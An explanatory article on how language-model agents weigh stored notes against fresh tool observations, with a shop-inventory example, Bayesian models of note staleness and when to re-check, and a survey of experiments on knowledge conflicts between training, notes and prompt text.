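# Whether language-model agents trust their own stored notes over fresh observations

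## What an agent's notes are and how they can disagree with the world

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. An agent is a language model run in a loop, in which it calls software tools, reads what they return and chooses its next action. Programmers use agents to write and test code, and businesses use them to answer customers' questions. Agents that work on one task for hours, or return to the same job day after day, usually keep notes on what they have found and what remains to be done. By the time an agent reads its notes, the world may have changed.

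A note can therefore disagree with what a tool returns now, and the agent has to act on one or the other. The agent may also act on the note without calling the tool, in which case it never discovers the disagreement. Researchers have started to measure both behaviors, mostly in 2026 preprints that use small constructed tasks. Here, an agent "trusts" a note if it acts on it, regardless of what happens inside the model.

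Suppose an agent handles orders for an online shop. On Monday it reads a stock-count sheet for blue mugs and writes "40 units in stock" in its notes. On Thursday a customer asks for 25 blue mugs. If the agent calls the shop's inventory tool, the tool returns 0.

### How an agent runs

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex CLI, a coding agent from OpenAI that runs on the user's computer. The same loop would go like this in the shop.

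1. The harness assembles a prompt. The harness is the software around the model that builds its prompt, runs its tools and stores its notes. The prompt is all the text the model receives: standing instructions, descriptions of the tools, the customer's message.
2. The model processes the prompt and generates either a reply to the customer or a request to call a tool. Here it requests a query for blue mugs.
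3. The harness runs the query. The model has no access to the shop's database and can only produce text that asks for the call.
4. The harness appends the result, 0, to the prompt. This result is an observation, meaning whatever a tool, file, screen or environment returns to the agent now.
5. The harness sends the longer prompt to the model, which again requests a tool or replies. The loop stops when the model writes a reply instead of another request.

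Codex sends the whole conversation again at every step, because the model itself keeps nothing from one step to the next. At each step, the model can use only what is in the prompt and what it learned in training, which is stored in its weights (the model's internal numbers).

Codex also adds to the prompt without rewriting it, since the server can reuse earlier computation only if the new prompt begins with the exact text of the old one. In Bolin's example, a user changes the working directory during a conversation, and Codex appends a message with the new directory and leaves the old message in place. So even an agent with no notes can have an outdated statement and its correction in the same prompt, and it has to follow the later one.

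### Why agents keep notes, and who writes them

An agent's prompt cannot grow indefinitely, because every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens (short chunks of text) it can handle in one call, counting both input and output. An agent that makes hundreds of tool calls can fill it. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, adds that a model's recall of what is in the window gets worse as the window fills, so developers have reason to trim well before the limit. Each session in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also starts with a fresh window, so the agent loses anything it learned in an earlier session unless somebody stored it.

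A note is any text that the agent or its harness stored earlier and puts back before the model later. Sometimes the model writes it on request. Anthropic's *Memory tool* documents a set of commands with which Claude can create, read and edit files in a memory directory, while the developer's application does the reading and writing. When a developer switches the tool on, Anthropic's servers add an instruction to the system prompt, the standing instructions that come first. It tells Claude to view the memory directory before doing anything else and to assume that its context window might reset at any moment. It doesn't tell Claude to check the files against the present state of things. The same page advises developers to have an agent mark a software feature complete only after an end-to-end test, which guards against notes that are wrong when the agent writes them.

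In Claude Code, Anthropic has Claude skip anything it can derive from the code, such as file paths, when it writes notes, and keep things like the user's preferences, deadlines and decisions. A similar rule would keep the mug count out of the shop agent's notes, since the agent can look it up. But it would allow a supplier's delivery date, which can change just as easily and which the agent may have no tool to check.

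In other cases the note comes from compaction, in which the harness replaces a conversation that has passed some length with a summary. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes a version in which the developer chooses the moment or sets a token threshold, and Claude writes the summary either way. So a model may well write both sorts of note, but if "40 units in stock" reached Thursday inside a summary, nobody decided that it was worth keeping.

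It is hard to predict what else will survive a summary. In the survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, Du (2026) uses the term "summarization drift" for the loss of rare details over repeated summaries. His example is an instruction never to call a company's production database directly, which might survive the first summary but be gone by the third. In the shop, "40 on Monday's sheet, 30 of them reserved" could become "40 units in stock", which leaves out the date and the reservations. A person cannot always check the result, either. OpenAI describes the item that its compaction service returns as opaque and not meant for humans to read.

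Du also puts the arrangement into two equations, which help to show where a conflict can arise:

aₜ = π(xₜ, R(Mₜ, xₜ), gₜ)

Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, xₜ, aₜ, oₜ, rₜ)

At step t the agent receives an input xₜ, such as a customer's message or a tool's result. The function R selects the relevant parts of the stored notes Mₜ, and the model π chooses an action aₜ based on the input, those notes and its goals gₜ. Then U updates the notes using the environment's feedback oₜ and any reward rₜ. Du compares Mₜ to a belief state, a running summary of a world the agent cannot see directly. In the classical theory, the agent revises its belief after each observation by a fixed rule of probability, but a language-model agent has no such rule. The notes and the new input are separate terms in the equation, but the harness gives them to the model as a single text, and how the model handles a contradiction between them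 depends on its training and on the wording.

### Where a note comes back into the prompt

An agent can get its notes back through its system prompt. According to Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, a Claude Code subagent (a helper that the main agent gives part of a job) with its own notes file loads that file along with its system prompt.

An agent's notes can come back to it in a message with the user's role, as if the person had typed them. Claude Code delivers its project file, CLAUDE.md, this way. People generally write that file themselves, but Anthropic also provides a command that has Claude generate a first version. In that case, the agent's own findings about the code arrive as a user message. A developer who writes her own summariser also sends the summary back as a user message.

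A note can also return as the result of a tool call. With the memory tool, Claude asks to view a file and the application sends back the contents as a tool result, the same form in which the inventory tool would return its 0. The agent can distinguish Monday's note from Thursday's stock count only by the call that produced each result and the file path in the memory call.

Claude Code combines these routes. At the start of every conversation, the harness loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of an index file, whichever comes first, and Claude opens the more detailed files when it needs them. If the mug count is in the index, the prompt already contains the count of 40 before the customer's message arrives, without the agent taking any action.

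The route may matter because models do not treat all parts of a prompt alike. Bolin lists the roles in OpenAI's interface from most to least weight their content should carry: system, developer, user, assistant. This ranking suits instructions because it settles whom the model should obey. But a stock count is a factual claim, and putting it in the system prompt doesn't make it more likely to be true. An agent that applied the ranking to facts would prefer Monday's count of 40 just because of its place in the prompt. Experiments can test whether models do this.

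### Three different disagreements

Papers on this subject often use the term "knowledge conflict" for any disagreement between two sources available to the model. The shop can produce three quite different kinds of disagreement.

If the maker enlarged the blue mug from 300 to 350 millilitres after the model's training ended, the weights would hold 300 and the catalogue in the prompt would give 350. Learned knowledge, which papers also call parametric knowledge or parametric memory, would then conflict with text in the prompt. The stock count is different because no training text described this shop's shelf on Thursday, so the weights hold no number that could conflict with 40 or 0. At most they supply general expectations, such as that shops sell things and that counts go out of date. Experiments on conflicts between training and a passage of text are therefore only indirect evidence about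 notes.

Whenever the agent has called the inventory tool, its note and the tool's result both appear as text in the prompt, one giving 40 and the other 0. The model can see this disagreement between note and observation, and it has to choose between the two passages, one of which comes from the agent's own earlier work.

The note may also disagree with the record it came from. Monday's sheet might list 40 blue mugs under "on order", which the agent wrote down as "in stock". Unless someone opens the sheet again, nothing in the prompt contradicts the note, so the agent can't find the error by reading more carefully. It has to take an action to re-check the note, which means comparing it with its source or with the current state before relying on it. Opening the sheet would expose the copying mistake but miss any sales since Monday. A query to the inventory tool would give today's number without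 explaining where the 40 came from.

To go back to a note's source, an agent needs a way to find it. A provenance link points from a note to the record behind it, such as the sheet's file name and row. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a related log that shows which agent and session a memory came from. But the source may no longer exist. Claude Code deletes old session transcripts after a retention period but exempts memory files, so a note can remain after the conversation that would show how the agent arrived at it is gone.

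### Which side is wrong

The newer number is not necessarily the right one. The table lists four ways the agent could end up with a note of 40 mugs and a tool result of 0 when the customer wants 25.

| What happened | On the shelf Monday | On the shelf Thursday | If the agent acts on the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shop sold out | 40 | 0 | It promises mugs the shop does not have |
| The agent copied "on order" as "in stock" | 0 | 0 | It promises mugs the shop does not have |
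| The tool queried the wrong warehouse | 40 | 40 | It rightly accepts the order |
| The shop sold 10, and the tool returned 0 because of a fault | 40 | 30 | It accepts an order the shop can fill, on a wrong count |

The note in the first row is stale, meaning it was right when the agent wrote it but is no longer true. In the second row, the note was wrong from the start, and a date on it would not help. In the third row, the note is right and the observation is wrong. In the last row, the note is stale and the tool is faulty, and the agent does the right thing by luck. The prompt contains the same pair of numbers in every row.

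Deference means acting on the note when it disagrees with the observation. As the table shows, this can be right or wrong. Counting every act of deference as an error assumes that the tool supplying the observation never fails. That assumption is reasonable in many experiments, since the researchers built the tool, but a deployed agent has no guarantee that its tools work correctly.

### Following the note and never looking

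Suppose the shop has sold out, so 0 is correct. The agent might call the tool, get 0, and still tell the customer that the mugs are available. Or it might take 40 from its notes and accept the order without calling the tool. The customer gets the same false promise either way, but the two failures need different tests. To measure how often an agent follows a note over a contrary observation, a researcher can put both numbers in the prompt and count the answers that rely on 40. To measure whether the agent checks the note, she can give it the note and access to the tool, then count the calls. The first test can't detect a failure to call the tool, because the prompt already contains the tool's result.

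A little arithmetic shows how much the distinction matters. Let c be the chance that the agent calls the tool, and d the chance that it goes by the note after seeing the 0. If an agent that does not call always acts on the note, the chance of a false promise is

(1 − c) + c × d.

With invented values of c = 0.3 for the chance that the agent calls the tool and d = 0.1 for the chance that it then wrongly defers to its note, the rate of false promises is 0.73. Training the agent never to defer wrongly (d = 0) only lowers the rate to 0.70. Getting it to call the tool nine times in ten, with d still at 0.1, lowers it to 0.19. An agent can therefore do very well on tests that show it both numbers and still make false promises at nearly the old rate.

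Still, it is often reasonable for an agent to rely on its notes without checking them, since much of their purpose is to save it from looking again. Anthropic recommends progress logs for software projects partly because a new session can then pick up the state of the work without exploring the code again. An agent that re-checked every line of its notes would lose that benefit. Whether a check is worthwhile depends on how fast the fact changes and how much harm a mistake would do. The danger is that having a note removes the agent's reason to check. Without its note, the shop agent would have no number to give the customer and would have to call the tool. Du warns that stale recall can be worse than no recall, and this is one way that could happen.

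Some cases fall between the two failures. Anthropic offers developers a feature that clears old tool results from the context window while leaving memory files in place. The shop agent might call the inventory tool on Thursday morning and get 0, and the feature might clear that result before the customer writes in the afternoon. The agent's log would include the check, but its prompt when it answers would contain only the 40 from its notes.

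Seeing the 0 doesn't update the note either. The agent can correctly turn the customer away and finish the session without editing the notes file, so on Friday it starts again with "40 units in stock".

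## When an agent ought to believe its notes

Probability theory provides a standard for judging whether an agent trusts its notes too much or too little. If the shop agent knew how often its notes are right when it writes them, how fast the stock changes and how often the inventory tool errs, it could calculate the chance that a note still holds. By this standard, an agent can be right to trust a note that turns out to be wrong about the shelf.

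Du compares an agent's notes to a belief state, a concept from the theory of partially observable Markov decision processes, in which how well an action turns out depends on a hidden state. In the shop, the hidden state is what is on the shelf, and the belief is a probability for each possibility. Du describes the aim of agent memory as a sufficient statistic, a record of everything in the agent's history that matters for its next choice. The note "40 units in stock" is not sufficient, because calculating the belief also requires the date and how the agent got the number.

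### What age and tool error do to a note

Simplify the shelf to two states, in stock and sold out, and suppose the note reads "in stock". The agent gets such notes right with probability 0.95 when it writes them. Each day there is a 5% chance that the shop sells out, and no deliveries arrive. After n days, the chance that the note is right is

p = 0.95 × (1 − 0.05)ⁿ.

For a ten-day-old note this gives about 0.57.

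Now the agent calls the inventory tool and gets "sold out". Say the tool errs with probability e, in either direction. The reading could have come about in two ways. Either the mugs are there and the tool is wrong, which has probability p × e, or the mugs are gone and the tool is right, which has probability (1 − p)(1 − e). Bayes' rule gives the note the first case's share of the total:

P(note right, given the contrary reading) = pe / [pe + (1 − p)(1 − e)].

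If the tool errs 2% of the time, the probability that the ten-day-old note is right drops from 0.57 to about 0.03, and an agent that still promised the mugs would be wrong to trust the note. If the tool errs 30% of the time and the note is one day old, the probability drops only from 0.90 to about 0.80, so the agent should stick with the note.

| Age of the note | Chance it is right before the reading | After a contrary reading, tool errs 2% | After a contrary reading, tool errs 30% |
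|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| 5 days | 0.74 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| 10 days | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.36 |
| 30 days | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

The formula crosses one half where p equals 1 − e, so if the two possible mistakes are about equally bad, the agent should believe whichever source is more likely to be right. With the tool that errs 30% of the time, it should believe the note for the first five days and the tool from the sixth. With the tool that errs 2% of the time, it should always believe the tool, because even a fresh note has only a 95% chance of being right.

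The agent can also call the tool again. With a tool that errs 30% of the time, two contrary readings would lower the probability that the one-day-old note is correct to 0.63, and three would lower it to 0.42, but only if the errors are independent. A tool that queries the wrong warehouse will query it again, so the extra readings provide no new evidence.

The assumption that no deliveries arrive matters a little. If the shop restocks as readily as it sells out, the ten-day-old note stands at 0.66 instead of 0.57, and at 0.04 after the contrary reading from the 2% tool. Wu, Ding and Huang (2026), in *ERRAND*, give the general version for a fact that flips back and forth, where q is the chance that the note is stale:

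q(t + Δ) = q∞ + (q(t) − q∞) e^(−κΔ)

Here Δ is the time since the last observation, and κ = λ + μ, where λ is the rate at which the fact departs from its recorded value and μ is the rate at which it returns. The limit q∞ = λ/κ is the long-run share of time that the fact spends away from that value, so the probability that a note is wrong levels off at q∞ as the note ages. If the mugs sell out at 5% a day and come back at 20% a day, a very old "in stock" note is still right 80% of the time, but only because the mugs are in stock that often, and the agent could guess as well without the note.

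### When looking is worth the cost

All of this starts after the agent has called the tool. To decide whether to call it, let q be the chance that the note is stale, L the loss from acting on a stale note and c the cost of a check that never errs. An agent that doesn't look expects to lose q × L. An agent that looks pays c and, in the simplest case, loses nothing more. So it should look when

q × L > c.

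Suppose a false promise costs the shop 20 dollars, and the only check is a phone call to the warehouse that costs 2 dollars in staff time. The expected loss from trusting a one-day-old note is 1.95 dollars, so the agent should skip the call. For a two-day-old note the loss is 2.85 dollars, so the agent should call. If the check is instead a database query that costs one cent, the agent should check even when it wrote the note that morning.

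The simple rule leaves out what happens when the check turns up bad news. The agent then has to turn the customer away, which costs something too, say K = 8 dollars, so the check saves only L − K. That moves the first worthwhile call from the second day to the third. And once the agent doubts the note so much that it would refuse the order anyway, a check can only help by rescuing a sale, which is worth K with probability 1 − q. The value of a perfect check is therefore

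min{ q(L − K), (1 − q)K }.

Wu and colleagues find a value that also rises with doubt and then falls. In the shop, it peaks at q = 0.4. The agent should phone about notes that are 3 to 26 days old. For older notes, it should assume the mugs are gone without phoning.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, analyze the case in which the check itself can err. They use a principle from decision theory, that information is worth paying for only if it could change what the agent does. When the stakes are high enough, the agent should therefore refuse without checking, because even a reassuring result would leave too much risk. With a ten-day-old note and a 2-dollar check that errs 2% of the time, the agent should do so once a false promise would cost the shop about 290 dollars.

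Whether an agent should check a note therefore depends on the action it is about to take as well as on the note. Wang and colleagues give the example of a shipping address that a user supplied sixty days ago. An agent might reasonably send printed documents there without asking, but should confirm the address before sending something valuable. They call this action-conditioned verification, and they built a gate, AMV-Guard, that applies it just before an agent acts. The gate identifies the stored facts the action depends on, estimates the chance that each is wrong, runs whichever checks are worthwhile, and then allows or declines the action.

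They tested the gate, AMV-Guard, in ToolSandbox, a simulated environment of messages, contacts and device settings, by altering facts after the agent had stored them. An agent that acted on every memory took a harmful action in 66.67% of the cases they could score. With AMV-Guard the figure was 0%, but the gate let the agent act in only 44.17% of cases. It did about a third less checking than a version that chose all its checks in advance. In AppWorld, a second simulated environment, a simplified version of the gate still let harmful actions through in 7.89% of cases, and the agent completed 28.0% of its tasks, compared with 35.5% without a gate.

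Wu and colleagues tested an agent that had to give up a step of work each time it checked a note. The agent, which ran on the small model Qwen3-8B, started with 26 true notes in a scripted world where paths close, settings flip and prices change without notice. When it never checked, it succeeded on 85.8% of the steps that used a note that still held and 6.3% of those that used a stale one. With a limit of 12 checking actions per hundred steps, their scheduler, ERRAND, reached 71.9% success overall, against 61.9% for a policy that re-checked eagerly without weighing the value of each check. With no limit, the eager policy spent 70.7% of its steps on checks and still finished 4.5 percentage points behind ERRAND under the limit. So an agent can check too much, at least when each check replaces a step of work.

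Both systems do this arithmetic outside the language model. How often a model checks its notes on its own has to be measured in experiments.

### Three notes from one guess

Bayes' rule lets an agent multiply evidence from several sources only if the sources err independently, and an agent's notes often don't. Suppose the shop agent guesses on Monday, without opening the sheet, that the mugs are in stock, and such guesses are right 60% of the time. The agent writes the guess in its progress log, the harness carries it into a summary, and the agent later copies it into a file of lessons. On Thursday the prompt contains three notes that agree, but together they are no more reliable than the original guess.

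If the odds start even, one guess of this kind raises them to 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5. An agent that took the notes for three separate findings would cube 1.5 and arrive at a probability of 0.77, though it still has only the one guess. If the tool that errs 30% of the time then contradicts the guess, the probability that the guess is right falls to 0.39, and the agent should believe the tool. An agent that counted the guess three times would put that probability at 0.59 and believe its notes instead.

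Some memory systems merge evidence in ways that make it easy to count copies of one guess as independent support. *Belief Memory* (2026) describes a system that combines supporting evidence with the noisy-OR formula, under which every new item of support reduces the remaining doubt. If three copies of a 0.6 guess each counted as support, the formula would give 1 − 0.4³, or about 0.94. Retrieval can add to the problem because, according to *Beyond Memory Majority* (2026), similarity search tends to return related memories together and miss the independent evidence that could overturn them. The same problem occurs between agents. Five agents that make the same claim may have each discovered it independently, or, as *When Not to Write Memory* (2026) points out, they may all be repeating one stale note.

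Reports that share some of their errors should count for more than copies of one report but less than independent reports. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) tests models on a task where the right weight is known exactly. Models received six reports on a yes-or-no question, three from each of two sources, and each report was right 65% of the time. Three agreeing reports from one source should count as three if their errors are independent, 1.70 if their errors have a correlation of 0.3, 1.27 at 0.6, and one if they are copies. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave three copies a weight of about 2.9, almost as if they were independent. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came within 0.01 of the exact weights at the two middle levels. But Haiku ran with reasoning switched off while the other two reasoned a little, so differences between the models may not fully explain the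 gap.

Telling models to count each source once can make them less accurate. The instruction helped Haiku when the reports were copies, but when the three reports were independent, Opus and Sol followed it and discarded good evidence. The prompts also told the models which reports shared a source and how strongly the reports depended on each other. A notes file seldom contains either fact, although provenance links would at least show when three notes come from one guess.

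An agent that stores its own answers and reads them back makes new copies all the time. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, studied that loop in a store from which nothing is ever deleted. They describe a model by its copy function, the probability that it gives a false answer when a certain fraction of the notes it reads are false. If f is the false share of a store with n notes, and γ(f) is the model's average chance of a false answer at that share, then each new answer moves the share by about

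(γ(f) − f) / n.

The share of false notes in the store tends to rise when the model's answers are false more often than the notes are. Chen and colleagues found that this average tendency does not predict how a run ends. They gave five open-weight models ten notes about an invented company, nine of which had the same one-digit error in a figure. At each of 150 steps, the model read eight notes drawn at random and answered a question, and its answer joined the store. Most runs ended with either nearly all or few of the notes false. Only 3.6% of 220 runs finished in between, compared with the 20.6% expected from an even spread. In two runs of Gemma 3 27B, each with its own invented company, seven of the eight notes read at the first step were false. In one run the model answered that step correctly and gave the true figure in 148 of its 150 answers, while in the other it repeated the error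 and gave the false figure in 146.

By the Bayesian standard, the agent's first false answer may be reasonable. If nine of ten notes agree and the agent has no reason to think they share an origin, its best guess is the majority answer. The agent errs later, when it treats its own answers as further evidence although it has observed nothing new.

Chen and colleagues also tried replacing 15 of the 150 answers with true records, roughly what an occasional check would supply. Without these, the false version took over in 47% of runs. With true records at the end of the run it took over in 40%, with records spread evenly in 33%, and with records at the start in 20%. An early correction has more effect because the store is still small and later answers build on it. So an agent that can make only a few checks should probably make them before it has written much on top of a note. Admitting new notes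 only if they agreed with the majority made things worse, because it kept the corrections out. These figures may not hold for deployed agents, which often search by similarity. When Chen and colleagues replaced random retrieval with a similarity search, the share of runs that the falsehood took over changed by as much as 50 percentage points. Many deployed agents can also edit or delete their notes.

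### Rates that nobody has measured

The worked examples depend on how often mugs sell out and how often the shop agent's notes are wrong from the start, and the agent wouldn't know either number.

One response is to learn from results how far to trust a note. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Memory as Belief*, use a Beta distribution to represent the chance that a stored lesson will help with the current task. Its two parameters count the evidence for and against the lesson, and both start at 1. A lesson that worked on its only trial would then have an expected value of 0.67, and one that worked 97 times in 100 would have 0.96, whereas raw success rates would rank the first lesson higher. In their system, BEAM, a small trained model predicts the two parameters from the task and the text of the lesson. After each task, BEAM runs the task again without each lesson in turn to see which lessons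 made a difference, and it trains the small model on the result.

On five sets of reasoning and programming problems, BEAM averaged 53.44% with one underlying model and 54.57% with another. The best competing memory systems averaged 49.51% and 52.14%, and the same models without memory averaged about 48%. But BEAM estimates whether a lesson is useful, not whether a fact is still true. Its equations don't make a note less credible as it ages, and these problems don't test for outdated facts because their answers don't change during a test. With BEAM, the shop agent would learn that its note "40 units in stock" had become worthless only after it had failed some customers.

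An agent that relies on wrong estimates can do worse than one that simply believes the latest observation. In another of Wu and colleagues' tests, a policy re-checked notes on a fixed schedule based on published estimates of how long facts last. It scored 68.3% while the estimates held and 46.7% when facts changed at a different pace. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) reports a small simulation, with no language model, of a fact that keeps changing. Bayesian updating that treated every observation as equally reliable scored 67.1, compared with 73.5 for believing the latest value. It scored 100 when given the true reliability of each source.

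A model's own confidence is unreliable. When Wang and colleagues gave their gate the raw confidence figures, it ran no checks and let harmful actions through in 65.83% of cases. That rate fell to 0% only after they adjusted the estimates against a large set of cases with known outcomes, which few deployed agents have. The loss from a mistake is no easier to obtain, since someone has to estimate it by hand unless the environment signals it.

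A rough bound on the chance that a note is stale is sometimes enough to decide. If a query costs one cent, the shop agent should look whenever that chance is above about one in a thousand, and any reasonable estimate for a shop's stock is at least that high. The decision is harder for the 2-dollar phone call because it depends on the daily chance of selling out. The agent should start to call when its note is 3 days old if that daily chance is 5%, 7 days old if it is 2%, and 14 days old if it is 1%.

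## Experiments on learned knowledge against text in the prompt

Most of what researchers know about how language models weigh one source against another comes from experiments that set what a model learned in training against a passage in its prompt. The shop agent seldom faces this conflict. Several of the papers call the learned knowledge "memory", so "tool-memory conflict" in a title refers to that knowledge, not to stored notes. A stored note belongs with the passage in this comparison, because it also reaches the model as text.

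### How researchers create the conflict

The design of these experiments has changed little since 2021. An experiment in the shop could use the blue mug that the maker enlarged from 300 to 350 millilitres.

1. The researcher asks a model how much the mug holds, without giving it any documents. The model answers 300.
2. She writes a passage that gives a different answer, 350.
3. She puts the passage and the question into a fresh prompt and records whether the model answers 300, 350 or something else.

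Over many questions, she can calculate the memorization ratio:

M = pₒ / (pₒ + pₛ)

Here pₒ is the share of questions on which the model keeps its original answer, and pₛ is the share on which it switches to the passage's answer. If the model keeps its answer on 20 questions out of 100, switches on 60 and gives a third answer on the other 20, M is 0.25. M excludes third answers, which can be numerous.

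It also doesn't show whether the model was right to switch. If the passages are always false, a model can get a perfect score by ignoring them all. Early experiments mostly measured which source a model preferred, and later ones also controlled which source was correct.

### Coherent text usually wins

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, replaced the answer in a passage with another name or number. In one altered passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan instead of Germany in 1917. They trained T5, a text-generating model from before the chatbot era, to answer questions from retrieved passages, and tested it only on questions it had answered correctly before the swap. The version trained on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, rarely gave the new answer more than half the time. It gave the original answer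 up to 20% of the time, and a version trained on news questions did so up to 75%. Many of the remaining answers matched neither source.

Larger models relied more on memorized answers. On questions like those in the training set, the memorization ratio rose from under 15% to at least 50% as T5 grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters. The ratio also depended on how Longpre and colleagues trained the model. When they added passages with swapped answers to the training data, so that memorized answers were no longer correct, the ratio fell from 27.1% to 1.9% on new questions whose answers also appeared in the training set. So training can largely determine how much a model relies on its prompt.

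Swapping one name for another can make a passage incoherent, such as one in which London is the capital of the USA and has the Washington Monument. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) suspected that models resisted such passages because of this incoherence. They asked eight models, including GPT-4, for an answer and supporting background, and dropped any question on which a model changed its answer after reading its own background. Then they had ChatGPT write a fluent passage supporting a different answer. The models tended to resist passages with a swapped name but accept the fluent ones. On PopQA, a set of questions about facts such as who directed a film, GPT-4's memorization ratio was 8.9% when it read two contrary passages and nothing else. The ratio counts only answers that matched either the model's original answer or the passages, and gives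 the share that matched the original.

GPT-4 kept its original answer much more often when the prompt also contained a passage it had written in support of that answer. With one passage on each side, the ratio was 65.4%, and with two contrary passages against one of its own, it was still 50.3%. The ratio reached 80% on questions about the most popular subjects. Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but their design does not show whether GPT-4 favored the supporting passage because it agreed with what the model had learned or because the model had written it.

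Length also mattered. When both passages were complete, ChatGPT chose the contrary answer 56.7% of the time. This fell to 18.8% when Xie and colleagues cut the contrary passage down to the bare answer, but doing the same to the passage supporting the model's own answer made almost no difference. Notes are often that short. If a model believes the blue mug holds 300 ml, a note reading "The blue mug holds 350 ml" gives it no reason to change its answer. A supplier's paragraph about the new design might be more persuasive.

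In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) used 1,294 questions on which either the model or the document could be wrong. They altered the documents by multiplying numbers by anything from 0.1 to 10, or by changing names slightly, heavily or comically. One question asked for the maximum daily dose of a drug, and the correct answer was 30 mg. Without a document, GPT-4o answered 20. It accepted the document's figure when that was 30 or 45, but went back to 20 when the document gave 3, 12 or 300.

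When its own answer was right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o followed the document in 60.8% of cases. Claude Opus did so in 31.3% (the paper's running text gives 15.7%). Both models followed a correct document about 90% of the time when their own answer was wrong, so Claude Opus's lower rate didn't come from ignoring documents. In general, models were less likely to adopt a document's value the further it was from the truth, and when they had given their own answer with high probability.

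A model that discounts implausible values has some protection against a garbled document but very little against a stale note. A stale note's value was once true, so it will usually look reasonable.

### A newer test, and the effect of instructions

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, argues that results on whether models keep their learned answers or follow the prompt seem to conflict because the studies tested different situations: a document alone, a document that competes with an answer the model has already given, and a task whose instructions specify which source to use. He tested five newer models on 450 PopQA questions. The contrary text was a single confident sentence, such as a claim that David Nutter directed a film that Gus Trikonis directed. The table shows how often each model gave the sentence's answer.

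| Model | Sentence alone | After the model had given its own answer | Told to use only the document | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 100% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 100% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 100% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 100% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 100% | 50.6% |

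For the second column of figures, Jeripity Venkata put the model's earlier answer into the conversation as its own turn, then had the user present the sentence as a new source that disagreed. When he instead used a single message telling the model what it had said before, GPT-5.5 still followed the sentence 98.2% of the time. So an earlier answer influenced the model more when it appeared as the model's own turn than when the user reported it.

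How well known a fact was also affected how often models switched after answering. Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched on 95.3% of the questions about obscure subjects and 71.7% of those about popular ones, with popularity measured by visits to the subjects' Wikipedia pages. GPT-5.5 showed almost the same drop, but Gemini 2.5 Flash showed hardly any. In this condition, 25.5% of DeepSeek V3's answers matched neither side, so its low switching rate doesn't mean that it kept its own answer nearly half the time.

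The instruction had the largest effect. For the last two columns, Jeripity Venkata used 100 of the questions and kept the sentence the same, but told the model either to answer only from the document or to use its own knowledge because the document might contain errors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from always following the sentence to following it 7.6% of the time. The two open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick, responded much less to the second instruction. The high rate of following the prompt therefore seems to be partly a default that developers can change, at least in the three commercial models.

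The preprint's single author didn't vary how coherent the text was, so his claim that coherence explains the older disagreement rests on the earlier papers. Without a document, GPT-5.5 answered 62.0% of the questions correctly and DeepSeek V3 39.6%, so in many cases a model that switched replaced one wrong answer with another.

### When the contrary text comes from a tool

Agents get most of their new information from tools, and a model might treat a tool's output differently from a passage. In *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs*, Cheng, Pan and Amiri (2025) asked seven models questions from tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge. They had each model answer once from its own knowledge and once with tools only, and counted a conflict whenever the two answers differed. The conflict rate was 14.1% for GPT-4o and 83.2% for an 8-billion-parameter version of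 Llama 3 adapted for tool use.

They then asked the models to resolve the conflicts. GPT-4o wrongly kept its own answer in 41.9% of the cases where the tool-based answer was right, and wrongly took the tool-based answer in 41.7% of the cases where its own was right. This would make GPT-4o about equally prone to either mistake, but the figures are hard to interpret. The paper defines tool bias as wrongly taking the tool-based answer in one place and as a general tendency to rely on tools in another. Its stated average conflict rate of 49.8% also doesn't match its table, where the seven rates average about 40%. A prompt that warned models about possible misinformation lowered the conflict rate by 0.3 to 4.3 percentage points.

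The conflicts in this study arose on their own, so a wrong tool-based answer could come from a faulty tool or from a model that had called the tool badly. Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues (2026), in *MemToC*, removed that ambiguity by supplying the tool's output themselves. They asked each model for its best guess on 542 factual questions with known answers, then repeated each question with a correct tool result, a plausible but wrong one, an error message or no result. Because they knew whether the guess and the result were right, they knew what the model should do. The table gives the range across four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

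| Model's own answer | Tool result | Best response | What the models did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Keep its own answer | Kept it in 6.5–17.1% of cases |
| Wrong | Right | Follow the tool | Followed it in 86.0–93.1% of cases |
| Wrong | Wrong | Reject both and report the disagreement | Repeated the tool's answer in 78.4–86.0% of cases |

The models generally followed the tool whether it was right or wrong. This makes some sense if a model has only its average accuracy to go on. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct guessed right on about 30% of the questions, so on average it should defer to any tool that is wrong less than 70% of the time. A better model would distinguish its reliable guesses from the others. In two of the four model families, a probe of the model's internal state ranked the correct answer near the top even when the model gave the tool's wrong one, so at least some of these models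 had information they didn't use.

Two annotators read 120 responses in which the models followed a wrong tool result. None of the responses acknowledged any disagreement, so a user would not have known there was one. In a separate exercise with 100 conflicts, the annotators generally preferred a response that pointed out the disagreement to one that picked a side without mentioning it.

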